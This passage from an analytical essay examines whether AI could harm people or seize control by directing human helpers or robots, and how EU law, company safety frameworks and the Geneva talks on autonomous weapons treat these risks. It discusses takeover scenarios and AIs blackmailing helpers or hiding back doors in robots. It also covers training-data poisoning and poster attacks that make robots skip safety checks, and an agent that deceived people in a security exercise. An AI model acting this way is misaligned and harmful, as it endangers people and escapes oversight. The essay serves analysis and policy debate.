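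The case is also poor evidence that an AI can use a person to carry out a plan, since the alleged mission led to an empty road. A chatbot that makes up a thriller with a distressed man may be very dangerous to him and to bystanders without being any closer to taking control of anything. To be a useful accomplice, he would have to notice what was really happening, report it accurately and change course when something went wrong, which would all be difficult for someone who is delusional.

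The family's lawyer also represents the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her. Their lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, a handful of such cases can show that this kind of harm is possible, but not how often it happens or whether an AI could cause it on purpose.

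### From an errand to a sustained crime

A locksmith tricked into helping an AI only has to believe one story for an hour, but an accomplice who knows he is helping an AI seize a power station has to accept the risk of prison, keep working for months, and tell nobody.

A secret gets harder to keep as more people share it and more months pass. If each of n accomplices independently has a 2% chance per month of confessing or informing on the others, the chance that the secret survives m months is 0.98^(nm).

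| Accomplices who know the plan | After one month | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 89% | 78% |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 30% |
| 20 | 67% | 9% | 0.8% |

Real accomplices influence each other. Gangs hold together through loyalty, fear and a share of the profits, and an AI that had collected compromising material on its helpers could threaten to release it if they talked. But a gang member usually knows the people he would be betraying, while a helper who has only received messages and payments may feel less loyalty and have less to fear.

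The AI could avoid much of this problem by hiding its purpose from the people who help it. It could split a crime into jobs that each look harmless, with one person buying a part, another delivering it and a third fitting it to a machine. But suppliers sometimes ask what a part is for, and whoever assembles the parts may recognise the result. Unwitting helpers also stop helping once they learn the truth.

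If an AI owned a lawful warehouse business through a human ally, the electricians who maintained the building could work there for years without having any secret to keep. Karnofsky's headquarters could run largely on this kind of labour, and only the ally would know he was working for an AI. So it may be easier for an AI to get months of useful work from people than to get one person to knowingly commit a crime, as long as the work looks normal.

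Readers of Understanding AI argued over how far people could serve as an "air gap", the physical separation of a computer from a network. One wrote that people already get large numbers of others to believe false things and act on them, citing the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Someone replied that such movements consist mostly of true believers, drawn in partly by each other's company. This person thought it unclear whether software could start a movement from nothing, but granted that a bot could easily have begun QAnon, the American conspiracy theory.

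### Physical bottlenecks

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject how these arguments use the concept of intelligence. They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more, and that people have always gained it by using tools. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. On this view, the comparison with tigers fails because people can use AI against an AI, whereas tigers can't use human inventions against us.

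Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give AI important work slowly, after it has proved reliable on less important work. An AI would gain access to power stations or payrolls only after a long trial. The trial would catch a system that often makes mistakes, but it might miss the AIs Karnofsky imagines, which mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity to act together.

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Lee doubts that one AI could ever be capable enough to do so. He points out that chess has simple rules and no hidden information, so a chess program can always get stronger with better algorithms and more computing power. But running an organisation or inventing a technology depends at least as much on knowledge, which doesn't transfer easily from one task to another. He therefore expects many AIs with different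 strengths, none able to take over the world.

Karnofsky's reply to arguments like Lee's is that a balance of power won't protect people if the AIs coordinate against them. Much therefore depends on whether AIs built by different companies for different purposes would side with each other. Karnofsky assumes they would, while Lee's argument is about what each could do alone.

Other sceptics think an AI could master the physical world only by interacting with it. Constantin still holds this view in *Rethinking AI*, although she has given up her earlier belief that machine learning would fail to produce real minds and now expects the industry to build them eventually. An AI that had read every boiler manual might still not know how a particular boiler behaves on a cold morning.

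This would slow an AI down, because metal takes time to cool and deliveries take time to arrive, however fast the AI thinks. Amodei expects powerful AI to work 10 to 100 times faster than people but accepts that the physical world's response time may limit it. Human workers could provide some of the missing experience. A person with a phone camera can show an AI a boiler, try what it suggests and report what happened. RentAHuman already collects this kind of data as part of its business.

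### Three claims about what AI could do

"An AI could overpower people" can mean at least three things, and the lack of a body matters to them in different ways.

| Claim | Physical work required | Could people supply it? | Does the AI need robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI could cause serious harm | Sometimes none, sometimes a few acts | Yes, in some cases without knowing the purpose | No |
| An AI could seize control | Running and defending whatever it controls | Yes, if enough of them keep cooperating | Not necessarily |
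| An AI could keep control without human labour | All repairs, mining, energy supply and manufacturing | No, by definition | Yes, or other machines that do the same work |

An AI doesn't need robots to cause serious harm. A criminal used Claude Code to extort hospitals and emergency services without any robots. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI need not stay active throughout a disaster, because one action could start failures that spread through interdependent systems. They also insist that anyone who predicts such a chain explain how it would spread and why the safeguards would fail. The claim that an AI could cause human extinction needs further support, since people live in many places and some would probably adapt even to a terrible disaster.

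Seizing control is harder to judge, because human rulers also depend on other people to carry out their orders. Windows Central's *Anthropic researchers say next-generation AI models will reduce humans to "meat robots"* reports that the Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken described a future in which AIs can do everything except physical work, and direct people through earphones, glasses and cameras. According to the article, his colleague Sholto Douglas interrupted to say that AIs would not necessarily want this.

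Such an AI would face the same problem as a ruler whose soldiers might refuse orders. It would have to get thousands of people to keep obeying after they learned that it was giving the orders, or prevent them from finding out. The evidence about errands doesn't come close to showing that an AI could do either.

Control might also pass to AI without anyone seizing it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual loss of influence in which people delegate more and more decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back. Each step could be voluntary, and people would still do the physical work. They add that delegation alone doesn't amount to a loss of influence, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system.

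Keeping control without human labour does require robots. They would have to mend the power lines in Lee's example, replace failed servers, mine metal and build more robots. Today's humanoids fall far short of this, and people still have to repair them when they break down. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, makes the same point and describes an AI that takes over a country, builds the robots there, and only then attacks humanity with biological weapons.

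An AI following that plan would depend on people for the years it took them to build the robots that would replace them. In principle, that gives people time to stop it. But a robot factory looks much the same whether its robots will serve their owners or be used against them, and Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. He also suggests that AIs could get workers to build robots with hidden back doors. Workers who thought they were making ordinary warehouse machines wouldn't know to refuse.

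Dependence on human labour also restrains an AI only if it needs to keep running. An AI that wanted to run for centuries would have a strong reason not to kill the electricians, at least until it could replace them. That reason would not restrain an AI that could achieve its goal in a week, or one that wrongly believed its robots were ready to do the electricians' work.

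## How do laws and safety policies treat the two channels?

Suppose the caretaker works in the European Union. If an AI tricks him into opening the door, the most relevant rule is the ban on manipulation in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Machinery safety rules matter more if a robot knocks him over. If an army sends the robot, the AI Act does not apply, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes, and governments still disagree about which rules should cover them.

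### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. A use is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The AI uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably weakening his ability to make an informed decision.
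3. He makes a decision that he would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to him or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A call in the owner's voice would probably meet all four conditions if it let burglars into the tenants' flats, but it would fail the fourth if its only purpose was to get a parcel delivered. The act's preamble says the company behind the system need not have intended the harm, which matters if an AI learns to deceive people without being told to. A separate clause bans exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, even without deception. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

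The third condition could be hard to prove because nobody can observe what the caretaker would have done without the call. With only one caretaker, there is no control group to compare him with, as there is in persuasion experiments.

Threats don't fit Article 5 well either. If an AI threatens to send the caretaker's messages to his wife, he fully understands what he is deciding, so he would have to rely on ordinary criminal law against blackmail.

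### When is a model too persuasive?

The AI Act also places duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can meet those duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four large-scale risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so manipulating one caretaker would not normally count.

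In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on which AI abilities call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the harmful manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale.

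Five months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had done the opposite and dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous abilities. OpenAI decided to track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy, and it judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria. By "severe" it meant thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

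The follow-up surveys by Hackenburg and colleagues partly support OpenAI's position, since most of the change in people's opinions had worn off within months. But if a caretaker has already been persuaded to let burglars in, a later change of mind doesn't undo the harm. OpenAI also signed the European code, so it had committed to assessing harmful manipulation whether or not its own framework listed it.

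### Machines that may not leave their task

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Makers must show that a machine meets safety requirements before they sell it, in some cases through an outside testing body. Perlo and colleagues explain that the requirements range from materials and emergency stops to the risk of trapping someone inside. The requirements also cover a machine whose behaviour changes as it learns, which must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

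An inspector can check whether a robot arm that welds car doors does its defined task safely. But companies want to sell robots that do almost anything, and these have no obvious defined task. A household robot may need to carry knives, lift people and open doors, and these actions are safe at some times and dangerous at others. Sinha and colleagues give the example of turning off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance.

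Engineers use technical standards to turn general requirements into tests, as they do with the contact-force limits for industrial robots. An ISO panel is working on a standard for what happens when a humanoid loses its balance, and expects to publish it by mid-2028, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. That would be about a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. The standard may make falls less dangerous, but it can't determine whether a robot should block someone's way.

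Perlo and colleagues compared American, British and EU rules in 2025 and found serious gaps in certification, testing and monitoring. No process existed for certifying robots that can enter homes, shops and schools, and they think it unrealistic to expect laboratories that test materials and locks to do this. Few benchmarks measured how safely such robots behave, and no law required companies to use them.

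The Machinery Regulation's monitoring rules are vague. They require that a machine can be corrected at all times, but Perlo and colleagues ask whether that means stepping in while it moves or sending it a software update, and who should be watching. They also see a contradiction in how long companies must keep records, because the regulation requires a year for data on safety decisions and the AI Act requires at least six months. This seems a smaller problem than they suggest, since a company that keeps everything for a year satisfies both.

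### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have joined. They add a separate protocol for each type of weapon, which binds only the countries that accept it. In 1995 they agreed to a protocol banning blinding lasers, reputedly before anyone had used one.

In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of government experts for "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The members had to decide what to do with those elements at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the rival proposals and the result.

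| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five other countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| A proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| What the conference adopted | A document whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

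The experts will also recommend whether the document should become a binding protocol. They have to agree by consensus, so one country can block that. A month earlier, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, also names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures in Geneva.

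Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, quotes a campaigner who called the agreement "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Both descriptions are fair, since the experts will now draft a whole document instead of a list of elements, but no country has accepted a new limit on its weapons.

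The conference endorsed the elements. According to 日本時事新聞, they include calls for countries to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and duration of use, and make it possible to switch them off where feasible. They also include the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

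Even a binding version might not cover much of what armed robots could do to people. The elements cover weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening, and exclude cases where a person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. The robots that took prisoners in Ukraine would probably fall outside that definition. The document will also explain how the law of armed conflict applies, but a ruler who sends robots against protesters may not be in an armed conflict. Human rights law would still apply, though the ruler may control the courts.

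### A robot that deceives its owner

Article 5 of the AI Act covers robots as well as chatbots, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that influence physical surroundings. If a care robot tricked an old man into signing away his savings, the robot's body would not exempt the company that sold it.

Getting anyone to check a robot's persuasive effects before it goes on sale is harder. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to consider the psychological stress of working with a robot, but a robot that charms its owner may cause no stress. Laboratories mostly test persuasion in text. If a robot in the room persuades people more than one on a screen, as Li's survey suggests, those tests could understate how persuasive the same model would be in a body. Perlo and colleagues found a significant lack of rules on people's emotional attachment to traditional robots, self-driving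 cars and software agents.

European data protection law raises a similar difficulty. It gives people the right not to be subject to certain important decisions made entirely by machine, and to ask for a human to step in. Perlo and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out how these rights would apply during a physical encounter. If a robot decides that the caretaker may not leave, he needs a human to step in immediately, but a reply to his request could take several weeks.

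### Software that leads a person to violence

Rules for robots don't cover an AI that gets a person to do the physical work. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for the safety of AI that acts in the physical world, deliberately leave out systems that act through people.

The company thresholds would probably miss many such cases too. Jonathan Gavalas's family alleges that Google's chatbot sent him out armed to intercept a truck, but the harm one man with knives could do falls short of the severe scale that Google DeepMind's threshold describes. If he had lived in the EU, Article 5 might have applied. His family would have had to show that the chatbot used a manipulative or deceptive technique, and Google could have answered that the chatbot had only gone along with a story he wanted to hear.

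### Can digital and physical safety be separated?

Sinha and colleagues argue that the two channels can't be separated, at least for robots that run general-purpose AI models, because a digital attack on such a robot can cause physical injury. Many of these models start from a language model trained on text from the internet. If an attacker has planted text there that pairs the phrase "for testing only" with instructions to ignore safety checks, a robot built on that model may ignore its own checks when someone uses the phrase. An attacker could also edit a warning sign out of the robot's camera images so that the robot walks into a dangerous area.

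Testing the parts separately may not be enough either. Some robots use one model to plan and another to move the limbs. Sinha and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the two can produce dangerous behaviour that neither would produce alone.

Their paper describes imagined robots and reports no experiments of its own, but researchers have demonstrated some of these attacks. Alt and colleagues cite trials with real robots in which malicious text on posters and bags got past safety mechanisms designed for language, even when lighting and viewing angle changed. They also point out that existing robot standards deal with harm from impact, so a robot that gently hands a knife to a toddler would meet them.

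This supports testing a robot's software and body together. It is a weaker argument for putting all AI under one set of rules, since a chatbot on a phone has no body to test.

### The case that existing law is enough

Laws against murder, assault, fraud and blackmail apply whatever tool the offender uses. A man who sends a robot to break someone's arm is guilty of much the same crime as one who uses a crowbar, and the extortionist who used Claude Code broke laws that predate it.

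EU countries must also adopt new product liability rules by 9 December 2026 that treat software as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim for physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm without proving that the maker was careless. Perlo and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on such rules might discourage companies from making useful robots. They also warn that new laws could add to the confusing overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

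In Geneva, the United States made a similar argument about weapons. The law of armed conflict already applies to every weapon, and the United States wrote in its paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on autonomous ones. It added that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians. It also argued that countries could follow a non-binding document without waiting for ratification and update it as technology changed.

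These arguments are convincing when a person uses an AI to commit a crime and the police can find him, but less so when nobody intended the harm. The agent in AISI's security exercise, for example, deceived people without being told to. Criminal courts usually look for someone who meant to do wrong or took an unreasonable risk. The threat of prison does not deter software, and compensation cannot help someone a robot has killed.

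Lawmakers can deal with part of this by naming a responsible party in advance. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company takes on the driver's legal responsibility while a car drives itself, and EU rules make a remote pilot responsible for each drone flight. A similar law could make someone responsible for every humanoid robot. Such a law would be harder to enforce for software agents because anyone can run one from a private computer, as the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did.
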